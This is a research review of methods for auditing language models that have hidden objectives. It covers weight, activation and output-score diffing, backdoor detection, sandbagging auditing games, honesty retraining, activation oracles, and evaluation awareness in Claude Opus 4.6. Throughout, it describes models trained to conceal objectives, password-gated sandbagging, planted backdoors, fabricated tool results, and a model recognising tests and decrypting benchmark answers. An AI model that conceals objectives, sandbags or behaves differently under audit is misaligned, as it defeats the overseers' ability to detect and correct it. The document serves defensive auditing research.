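Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the earlier model's middle-layer activation from the later one's and averaged the result over all passages:

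*δ* = average of (*h*after − *h*before)

Even on unrelated text, *δ* indicated the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, converting *δ* into tokens gave words such as "Culinary". When the researchers added a multiple of *δ* to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a cake-baking method.

They then gave these activation results to a GPT-5 auditor, which could also prompt both versions of the model. Across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the auditor identified the broad subject for 91% after at most five prompts. Without the activation results, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It recovered most of the specifics for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them.

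The 52-point gap is far larger than any white-box advantage in *AuditBench*, but this test was easier in that twenty of the models had learned false facts, not objectives, and had no training against confession. It was also harder for the black-box auditor, which could only chat and lacked scaffolded sampling and raw text completion, the tools that did best in *AuditBench*. The gap was even wider with a weaker auditor model, which suggests that a better auditor recovers some of the missing information by asking better questions.

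### Keeping the main direction of a weight change

Activation differences depend on the text the auditor runs through the models, but weight differences don't. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives a matrix of changes, Δ*W*, for each part of the network. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites that matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

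Here *v* is a direction the pattern responds to, *u* is the direction it writes in response, and *σ* is its strength. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes rebuilding the target with only the strongest pattern. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post detailing the same method, reports that most matrices in the *AuditBench* targets it examined had a stable rank, defined as (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + …)/*σ*₁², between 1 and 2. In those matrices, the strongest pattern made up at least half of the total squared change.

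The researchers guess that this pattern carries the planted behaviour and that the weaker patterns carry the training against confession. They haven't verified this, but the rebuilt models' behaviour is roughly consistent with it. When asked to name a quirk, the full version of the target that favours Anthropic staff gave a generic answer about hedging, while the rebuilt version wrote that it might be too agreeable towards users with certain professional affiliations.

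A GPT-5 auditor read answers to 15 such prompts and made ten guesses. It succeeded on 85–98% of document-trained targets but only 18–38% of transcript-trained ones. Scaffolded text completion had reached 83–87% on the document-trained targets with a weaker auditor and no earlier checkpoint, so it isn't clear how much access to the weights helped. The method did no better than plain chat on transcript-trained targets, which more closely match an insider's attack.

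This is probably because removing the concealment training can at best restore the model as it was before that training, and transcript-trained targets rarely confessed even then. The method also assumes there is one behaviour to isolate. On a model with the 52 reward-model biases from the earlier auditing games, the strongest pattern alone revealed nothing, but with the top three, the auditor named three biases and began to suspect reward models.

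### Making the same comparison from outputs

A language model scores every possible token before picking one. An auditor who can see those scores for both checkpoints can compare the models without using their activations or weights. The ICML paper does this with adversarial decoding, which amplifies the difference between the two sets of scores to bring out tokens that the target would normally suppress. This method matched the SVD method on *AuditBench*. It also worked without the earlier checkpoint when the researchers used a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

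The ICML paper calls this black-box access. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, call it grey-box, which seems more accurate, because ordinary black-box auditors see text and not a full list of scores. Their own method has the fine-tuned model continue raw text from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The". It ranks each possible next token by

(1 + *β*) log *p*after − *β* log *p*before,

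where *p* is the probability each model gives the token and *β* is usually 1. Suppose training raised the probability of "Halden" from 0.3% to 3%, while some common word stayed at 20%. The formula gives "Halden" a weight of 0.03²/0.003 = 0.3 and the common word 0.2²/0.2 = 0.2, so the rarer word becomes the likelier choice.

They tested 20 pairings of a model with a set of planted false facts, using the same fine-tuned models as Minder and colleagues. Their method recovered more than activation differences did in 19 of the 20, often including exact names and numbers, and took 17 seconds on average, compared with 48 minutes. On these targets, access to activations gave no advantage over access to output scores.

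Their published scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, also allow a rough comparison by target size. Between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B, the average for activation differences fell from 2.7 to 2.1. The average for their own method fell by roughly a point from about 4.3, but most of that drop seems to come from unsuitable settings, since other settings raised the larger model's average to 4.36. Plain sampling from the fine-tuned model, without subtracting the earlier one, did much worse on the larger target, averaging 3.71 on Gemma-3-1B and 1.82 on Qwen3-32B. Activation differences averaged 2.4 and 2.1 on the same two models.

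The white-box advantage over plain sampling therefore rose from −1.3 points on the smallest model to about +0.2 on the largest. This fits the prediction that black-box audits lose more as targets grow. But the two models come from different families, and the targets weren't hiding anything. An auditor with output scores from both checkpoints would also have done better than one using activation differences at either size.

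Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) use output scores even more simply in *Diff Mining*. They run both models on ordinary web text and list the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often. On the 70-billion-parameter copy of the Haiku target, the list included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and several names of chemical elements, and it pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. Variants of "AI" filled the top four places. The researchers knew the biases when they matched tokens to them, so an auditor who didn't would probably learn less from the list. It would still suggest what to ask about, which is often the hardest step.

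Comparing only the text of the two models' replies is weaker. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to both models in each pair. In one method, a language model described the differences between the replies and grouped them. In the other, a separate reader model processed the replies, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) picked out features that appeared more often in one model's text. The methods performed about equally well. Because the SAE used only the reader's activations, both methods analysed only text, so the result is not evidence about whether access to the target's internals helps.

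Both methods detected that one model gave risky financial advice, but missed that another had learned to assume its user was a woman, since that never showed in its replies to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed this assumption.

An earlier checkpoint can also help an auditor who has no special tools. According to *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an Alignment Forum post, agents that compared two models beat agents that examined only one when the change was subtle. If an experiment gave the earlier checkpoint only to its white-box auditors, it would therefore attribute some of the checkpoint's benefit to access to activations or weights.

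### Behaviours that leave no trace on ordinary text

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the Halden model favoured its sponsor only for customers in one port, it might process ordinary text almost exactly as the earlier checkpoint does. Comparing the two models' activations or output scores would then reveal little unless the auditor found the trigger by chance, but their weights would still differ.

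Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested checkpoint comparison on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with planted backdoors. Their best method takes the strongest patterns in the weight change and estimates which output tokens each one promotes. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten. Comparing output scores worked as well as any other method on the basic backdoors, but output and activation comparisons both did poorly on versions trained to stay close to the original model on ordinary text. Those versions are the clearest case in which a developer gains from having the weights. But an attacker who anticipates a method can defeat it, and each kind of comparison failed against some variant, so comparing weights isn't a general solution.

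The experiment also shows how easily an auditor could be misled. The researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger just as high in these controls, so it had detected that the trigger was in the fine-tuning data, not that the data had planted a backdoor. The researchers also scored their results by checking the rank of a word chosen in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

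Telling a bad change from a harmless one seems harder in general. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used an SVD of weight differences to separate harmful fine-tuning from benign. The method scored between 0.57 and 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and did worst when the benign models were closely matched. It came from *Watch the Weights* (2025), where it had caught every triggered request to five backdoored models. Without the earlier checkpoint, using only the final weights, it still worked perfectly on two of the five but did no better than chance on another.

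*SilentCall* (2026) compared each agent that had a backdoor for making hidden tool calls with a model fine-tuned on the same data minus the poisoned half. Activations on untriggered prompts separated the two clearly at 8 billion parameters but only barely at 4 billion, while the size of the weight change separated them at both. This is mildly encouraging for white-box audits of larger targets, but it comes from only two similar model sizes. A developer also wouldn't normally have a clean version of the suspect model for comparison.

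### Whether the traces would survive broad post-training

Minder and colleagues see their result partly as a warning about model organisms. They think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along *δ* with the original model's. The fine-tuned model then got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

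If that is the cause, more varied training should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts reduced it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the auditor could no longer reliably name even the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Kocher and colleagues' output-score method outperformed activation differences at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each one about the false facts.

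An insider's data would be far more diluted than that. If the engineer's 3,000 conversations were mixed with a million others, the ratio would be over 300 to one. The traces did survive when Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before any chat training, but in that experiment the narrow training came last, whereas the Halden conversations would be mixed in with everything else. A company that saves checkpoints throughout post-training could compare neighbouring ones. Each comparison would then include less legitimate change, but it wouldn't separate the Halden examples from others in the same stretch of training.

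Model size might matter less than the training mixture. In Minder and colleagues' statistical analysis, the choice of target model, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, had no clear effect on the auditor's grades in most cases. But these targets were all narrowly trained, and a commercial model differs from them in both size and training.

Narrow training doesn't always leave a trace either. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained medical biases into Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. With no unrelated data in the training set, the activation differences on web text contained almost nothing relevant to the bias. This may be because the training set included matched cases without the trigger, in which the model had to answer normally. The invented engineer took a similar precaution with the Halden model.

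They also found that crude training can make white-box tools look worse than they are. Among 19 organisms built on a one-billion-parameter model, the logit lens recovered more from those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Correcting for realism could therefore increase or reduce the white-box advantage.

Wang and colleagues then audited 163 versions of their biased medical model. The auditor, Gemma 4 31B, started with ten of the target's biased answers and could ask further questions. They also measured how often each target's written reasoning openly relied on the bias, and this rate correlated with black-box audit success at 0.79. Some of the correlation may reflect differences among the three biases, since the auditor did best on race and worst on age. But black-box audits are plausibly easier when the target writes down its reasons, and they should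 become harder if more capable targets stop doing so.

White-box tools did not make up for this. The researchers gave the auditor honesty steering, SAE features or the Jacobian lens (a refinement of the logit lens that accounts for the effect of later layers). All three helped with the race bias, where black-box audits already did best. With the age bias, where the auditor most needed help, honesty steering lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

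### Retraining a model to recover hidden abilities

A sandbagging model, one that deliberately does badly on tests, can lead evaluators to underestimate how dangerous it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were both built on Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on most tasks unless its input contained a password, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion. The blue team wasn't allowed to use model diffing, which compares a model with the one it came from.

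In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple formulas that score activations as honest or deceptive. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging and judged Cedar, which was sandbagging, the only one fit to deploy. One of the honest models was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. Black-box methods had mostly worked in an easier trial game, where the sandbagging models followed an instruction to underperform and sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Cedar made the kind of mistakes a weaker model makes, so nothing in the transcripts showed that they were deliberate.

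The probes did better than the team realised. They gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives in other models, and the team didn't trust them. After the game, the researchers tried SAEs and found some suspicious features, but they could not agree whether these would have helped a team that didn't know the answer.

In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. It took one correct worked answer from a stronger model, trained the target on it repeatedly, and retested. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking tasks. When the researchers did so later, Oak's score rose by 35 points, compared with only 13 from the password, so training had evidently taught Oak something as well as removing the sandbagging.

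The same effect causes false alarms. One honest model gained 10 points on science questions, and the team kept classifying it as sandbagging. By the end, the team had classified two of five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A company that only wants to know what a model can do could train every model this way and then measure it.

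That shortcut doesn't work for hidden objectives. Training the Halden model on a fair comparison of carriers might remove the bias, but someone would first have to suspect that bias. Training Oak on one task also didn't improve its performance on another, so a narrow objective could persist through training on other tasks.

The method could also become harder to use as target models improve. It needs correct demonstrations, which came from a stronger model here, but a developer's newest model may have no stronger model to learn from. Reinforcement learning could replace demonstrations where the developer can judge results, but a model might underperform so consistently that it never produces a good answer for training to reward. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a capable model might perform well only while it recognises that it is in training. Their two sandbagging models had no such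 strategy and shared the same base model, so the game doesn't show how the method's effectiveness changes with target capability.

### Training a model to disclose its objective

The auditor can also retrain the model to be honest, without having to guess its objective. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half of them, the model gives a wrong answer to a factual question and admits it when asked. In the other half, it answers correctly and confirms that it did.

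They then gave the model long tasks with a system prompt that set an objective and told the model to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, which is close to the Halden case. Under questioning, the retrained model almost always admitted to a hidden objective when it had one, and almost never when it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of admissions that were true with the share of hidden objectives admitted, was 0.98. The ordinary model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. Further questions recovered 28–100% of the objective's details from the retrained model, depending on the task, and none from the ordinary model.

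The training worked much less well when the wrong answers came from another source and the model learned only to admit them. It also depended on the admissions matching what the model believed, even when that belief was false. Both results suggest the method makes a model more willing to report what it already represents as true. But the training also made GPT-4.1 less obedient to system prompts in general, and its compliance fell from 72% to 61% when a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt. Some confessions may therefore be ordinary disobedience to the instruction to keep quiet.

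Changing a model's weights counts as white-box access, although Li and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service without seeing its weights. It is uncertain whether retraining beats prefill, the best black-box tool. They could not prefill GPT-4.1's answers, so they tried prefill on Claude Sonnet 4 and recovered every detail on all four tasks. Claude was already more forthcoming, disclosing up to 40% of the details without prefill. When the researchers also supplied an innocent cover story, prefill recovered 40–48% less on three of the tasks. A cover story did not affect the retrained GPT-4.1 on three of its four tasks. Retraining may therefore have a larger advantage against targets that can lie convincingly, but nobody has run both methods on one model.

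Li and colleagues expect self-report training to become more useful as models get better at introspection, but they tested only GPT-4.1. Their tasks would be a poor test of that prediction even with several sizes of model, because the prompt stated the objective and the model only had to repeat it. A model that learned its objective from examples has to recognise a pattern in its own behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found higher confession rates in document-trained targets, which suggests that knowing how to describe the objective matters.

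The best evidence on the effect of model size still comes from Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters, whose accuracy roughly doubled between Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Those adapters were trained on hundreds of examples of models describing planted behaviours, whereas Li and colleagues train models without mentioning objectives. Their method relies on honesty about small factual errors generalising to honesty about everything else. A larger model could generalise that lesson further, or it could learn more precisely that the lesson applies to quiz questions.

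## What small and large models know but do not say

A model may fail to disclose an objective either because it was trained to conceal it or because it can't describe what it learned. In the invented case, the engineer trained the Halden model to deny its bias, but a model that learned a preference only from examples might be unable to describe it. More capable models should be better at describing what they have learned, but this ability does not make a model trained to conceal an objective more likely to disclose it.

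### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Some play a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it. The word doesn't appear in their training data. Another model follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, but won't say what it decoded. The remaining models learned from 500 questions and answers that their user is always a woman, or always a man. When asked how much iron to take, the model trained to assume a female user recommends the amount for most women but claims not to know the user's gender.

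The word and gender models are versions of Gemma 2 9B, and the instruction model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B. The auditors were models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Each was given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the target and the output of one tool, and then guessed the secret. The table shows the results when the exchange was a direct demand for the secret. The instruction figures are similarity scores from a GPT-4 judge, and the others are success rates.

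| Secret | No tool | Best white-box tool | Best black-box tool | White-box advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1% | 4% (logit lens) | 7% | −3 points |
| Encoded instruction | 13% | 52% (tokens whose vectors most resemble the activations) | 97% | −45 points |
| User's gender | 50% | 87% (sparse autoencoder features) | 98% | −11 points |

User persona sampling was the best black-box tool for all three secrets, and prefill was nearly as good for the instruction and the gender. Both did badly on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that one English token. Asking for the word in another language notably improved the results.

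White-box tools did much better at finding the word when the model was asked for a hint, raising the auditor's success from 42% to as much as 85%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a demand for its secret without computing it, so the secret is often absent from the activations. This is good evidence that an auditor who reads activations still needs a prompt that makes the model compute the hidden information. But the only comparison was with an auditor who read a single hint, and one who read ten might have guessed the word too, so the result doesn't show that white-box tools beat black-box ones on such prompts.

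The black-box figures depend partly on well-chosen prefill wording. Ten different prefills for the gender models scored between 45% and 88% on practice questions, and the researchers, who knew the answers, kept the best one. Wording hardly mattered for the encoded instruction, where all ten scored at least 98%.

Weak auditors probably lowered the white-box figures. The small models couldn't reliably filter out irrelevant items from more than about 50 feature descriptions, so the researchers split the task into stages. A stronger auditor would presumably do better, but on the gender models it could do little more than match the black-box success rate, which was already 98%. In an earlier draft of the paper, the researchers hadn't mixed ordinary chat into the training data for the word and gender models, and white-box tools looked unrealistically effective on the word models.

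These experiments can't show how the white-box advantage changes with the size of the target model. White-box tools were furthest behind black-box tools on the largest model, but its secret was also of a different kind, written in its prompt.

### How an activation oracle learns to answer

Karvonen and colleagues later trained oracles that did better on the same secrets. Each oracle trained on about a million examples from the original model, which had not yet been taught a secret. In 600,000 of them, the oracle received activations from a stretch of text and had to write the words just before or after it. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true or a review was positive. The last 64,000 were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone it specified for the assistant.

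To insert an activation *v*, the researchers add it to the oracle's own early-layer activation *h* at a placeholder token:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Rescaling *v* to the length of *h* gives every inserted activation a suitable size, whichever layer it came from. The oracle can then read a fine-tuned version of the model without further training.

The oracle scored 21% on the secret word, which changes the white-box advantage from −3 points to about +14. This comparison is rough because the oracle's figure covers twenty words, while Cywiński and colleagues describe training on three. On the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier white-box tool. It was still 38 points behind user persona sampling. On gender, it at least matched the best black-box tool. As with the introspection adapters on *AuditBench*, the improvement came from a new tool, and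 the target models stayed the same size.

One test covered oracles for four models but involved no concealment. The researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people, gave each model a sentence containing only a name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. For three open models with 8, 9 and 70 billion parameters, training raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14%. For Claude Haiku 3.5 the oracle reached 35%, but its training differed in several ways, so the higher accuracy may be unrelated to the target's capability. The fine-tuned models themselves answered open questions correctly more than 80% of the time, so asking a model that wasn't hiding anything worked much better than reading its activations.

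The oracle's training also lets it give answers that seem more informative than they are, by recovering the words near an activation and paraphrasing them, which tells the auditor nothing new. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. On three tasks where paraphrasing couldn't help, oracles did no better than chance or barely better. For example, when an oracle had to read the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. A LessWrong post on this work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, adds that an oracle scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, when predicting which of two answers the target was about to give.

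Text inversion can't explain the success on the secret word, which appeared nowhere in the text. But an auditor who doesn't know the answer would struggle to tell a real reading from a paraphrase or an invention. The oracles aren't trained to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues found that they often answer confidently when they are wrong.

### What a small model can't put into words

Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but can't report. They collected 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 prose excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by writers with nine different native languages. They removed documents that gave the answer away. Inferring a writer's age, period or native language should help a language model predict the next word, but training as an assistant probably doesn't teach it to report what it infers.

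Researchers asked Qwen3-8B about the native language of each document's writer, using 32 different wordings of the question. They gave it either the document itself or only natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random places in the document. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. Its activations apparently contained clues to the writer's native language that it couldn't use when asked directly about the document.

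Part of the improvement may have come from the descriptions used to warm-start the NLA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, wrote them after reading the text and picking out the features most useful for predicting the next word. Training on them could have taught the NLA to name a period or a kind of author, as well as to read activations. To separate the two effects, one could train Qwen on Sonnet's descriptions with the text as input and no activations, then ask it the same questions.

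Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the documents, was much more accurate than Qwen. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that this leaves less room for NLA descriptions to help, and that their test suits only models about as capable as Qwen3-8B. So when a model simply can't put what it knows into words, the white-box advantage may shrink as the model improves.

That inference is uncertain even for this kind of knowledge, because the experiment measured black-box accuracy for both models but tested an NLA only on Qwen's activations. On harder questions, Opus may also know things it doesn't say. Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing stronger models on attributes that those models can't reliably report. If such attributes always exist, the white-box advantage would shift to more obscure facts. However, some obscure facts may be missing from the activations too. Opus was much less accurate on bloggers' ages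 than on periods or native languages, and age was also one of the few measures that better NLAs didn't improve.

This result is much weaker evidence about information that a model is withholding. A strong reader can infer a blogger's age from the post without using the target. But a planted preference for Halden Freight exists only in the target's weights, so Opus could not learn of it from a customer's question about shipping, however closely it read. The auditor has to get that information from the target, and a more capable target may be better at withholding it.

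A more capable model could still be easier to audit if nobody trained it to conceal its hidden objective. If a small model favours Halden but can't describe the habit, a larger one with the same habit might report it when asked. The low confession rates of transcript-trained models on *AuditBench* may partly reflect the same inability to describe their own habits, which better self-knowledge could reduce.

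Bazzani and Mossing ran one test that came closer to withholding. They gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. The NLA's descriptions of the made-up passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". On honest transcripts, only about 1% of descriptions were false alarms. But results varied greatly between training runs of the NLA, and an auditor who knew the tool was broken could have caught the fabrication by reading the transcript.

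### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA could explain a mistake by Qwen. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen picked the marked answer, the mark might have misled it, or it might have made the same mistake anyway. NLA descriptions became better at separating these cases early in training, then stopped improving, and none of the changes to the NLA's design helped. They cite a larger experiment by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues as a possible reason.

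That experiment, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used thousands of odd behaviours from ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misreported the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30. The original names had evidently caused the error. Karvonen and colleagues turned such tests into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour, and asked a second model which claims were true. That model could read the transcript and, in some runs, consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) up to five times.

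Each score below is the chance that the model ranked a true claim above a false one, based on 1,294 claims about Gemma. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Predicting model | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

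None of the tools helped any of the models, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. More tool calls didn't help, nor did a night of automated prompt tuning by Claude Fable 5. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either, so the white-box advantage was about zero or negative for targets of 8 and 27 billion parameters.

The tools did change predictions, but for Opus the gains and losses roughly cancelled. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. In one case, a user asked what goals people set when streaming on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from a default setting for another tool, the only place it appeared in the prompt. The NLA's text mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter.

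Karvonen and colleagues also question how often auditors need these tools to think of an explanation. They took four odd behaviours from the original NLA paper, including the answers in Russian, and described them to two versions of Opus that predate that paper. For each behaviour, both models named the cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An auditor still has to notice the behaviour first, which is often the hard part of finding a hidden objective.

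The experiment favours the transcript more than a hidden-objective audit would, because every cause was in the prompt, where the auditor could read it. A planted objective is absent from the prompt, so it can show up in the activations as a concept that doesn't belong there, such as a sponsor nobody has mentioned. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why activation tools do well on narrowly fine-tuned models. Their advantage could be smaller for an objective that arose gradually over varied training, because it might not produce a concept so clearly out of place.

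Results from Karvonen and colleagues also weaken the case for building interpreters from a copy of the target. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models, on a narrower task. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it may take more training data to appear when the behaviour is varied.

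### Reasoning that a model never writes down

A transcript is most useful when the target writes out its reasoning. If more capable targets do more of their reasoning internally, black-box auditors will lose some of that evidence, and white-box tools would be an obvious way to recover it. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested whether NLAs can do this yet.

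Researchers gave open models about 900 problems from school maths competitions and required an immediate answer, so any reasoning had to happen internally. They then read the NLA's description of the last activation before the answer. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B solved only 15% and 18% of the problems, so the main analysis used the 123 easiest. Each model solved 45 of these.

| What the NLA's text contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
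|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, somewhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of relevant reasoning | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The NLAs did worst on wrong answers, where an auditor would most want an explanation. Only 6% of Gemma's wrong answers and 3% of Llama's came with even a hint of a mistake that might explain them. In one of the best cases, the NLA's text suggested that Gemma had looked for the wrong kind of number, which fitted its answer. But Opus easily guessed the same mistake without seeing the text.

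Even the apparent successes may be guesses, because an NLA that recovers the problem and the likely answer from an activation could make up plausible steps between them. Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statement alone. The best of ten imitations reconstructed the activation as well as the NLA's own text did, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the NLA extracted any reasoning from the activation.

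The NLAs were also too imprecise for this kind of detail. In one problem, the researchers varied the price of a can of soup and recorded the activation for each version. For all three NLAs they tested, the average of those activations was closer to the true activation than the NLA's reconstruction was. Gemma's NLA still captured some of the difference between prices, but the NLA for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, apparently captured none.

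Larger targets did not clearly make this easier. Qwen's NLA was nearly useless, but Gemma's and Llama's did about equally well, even though Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma. The three models come from different families and their NLAs were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Hu and Greenblatt point out that models of this size may not do much complicated reasoning internally, in which case there was little to find. A frontier model may do more, but its reasoning could also depend on finer distinctions than an NLA can reproduce.

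They suggest that some of these failures might go away if NLAs became better at reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing's results give some reason to doubt this. Late in training, their NLAs got worse at naming a plausible solution method in a similar maths test on Qwen3-8B, even though reconstruction kept improving. Better reconstruction may therefore have to come from a different design, or from a training objective that rewards describing the reasoning itself.

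For now, a target that reasons without writing its reasoning down would probably make both kinds of audit harder. The black-box auditor would lose the written reasoning, and the white-box auditor would recover only fragments of the unwritten reasoning. The white-box advantage would grow only if those fragments were more useful than the behavioural evidence the black-box auditor still had.

A simple hidden motive may be easier to read than a calculation. The Haiku target's motive was a broad theme, which an auditor could recognise without exact numbers. But if the Halden model silently worked out which customers might be auditors and favoured its sponsor only with the other customers, the auditor would need to follow several steps of reasoning, as in the maths problems.

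## Pre-release audits of models that recognise tests

Most of the targets so far were model organisms, which are models with faults planted by researchers. A further difficulty for a company auditing a new commercial model before release is that the model may recognise the audit as a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is spoken if the model mentions it in its answer or written reasoning, and unspoken if only its activations suggest it.

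Black-box audits are the most vulnerable to test recognition because they infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in the test. If the Halden model could tell an auditor from a customer, it could compare carriers fairly for the auditor and go back to recommending Halden after release. The audit transcripts would look like an honest model's. Activation tools still need a prompt that brings out the bias, but they might reveal that the model has recognised the test, which would warn the auditor not to rely on its fair answers.

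Commercial models recognise tests, and sometimes this is obvious without looking inside them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* described cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Anthropic has since acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company thinks this could weaken the evidence from behavioural tests, and has tried to make the tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on transcripts of real internal use.

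### Unspoken recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail. In a simulated company, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and nothing in its written reasoning suggested that it doubted the scenario. But the natural language autoencoder (NLA) text for its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

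Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated NLA text for each token, and had a language model judge whether the text referred to a test. They counted a transcript if at least one of the 50 results was positive. The judge had to ignore text that only described an exam-like format, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples.

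Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 showed signs of awareness in 16% of tests of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, though it never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. It mentioned one more than 5% of the time only on the blackmail test.

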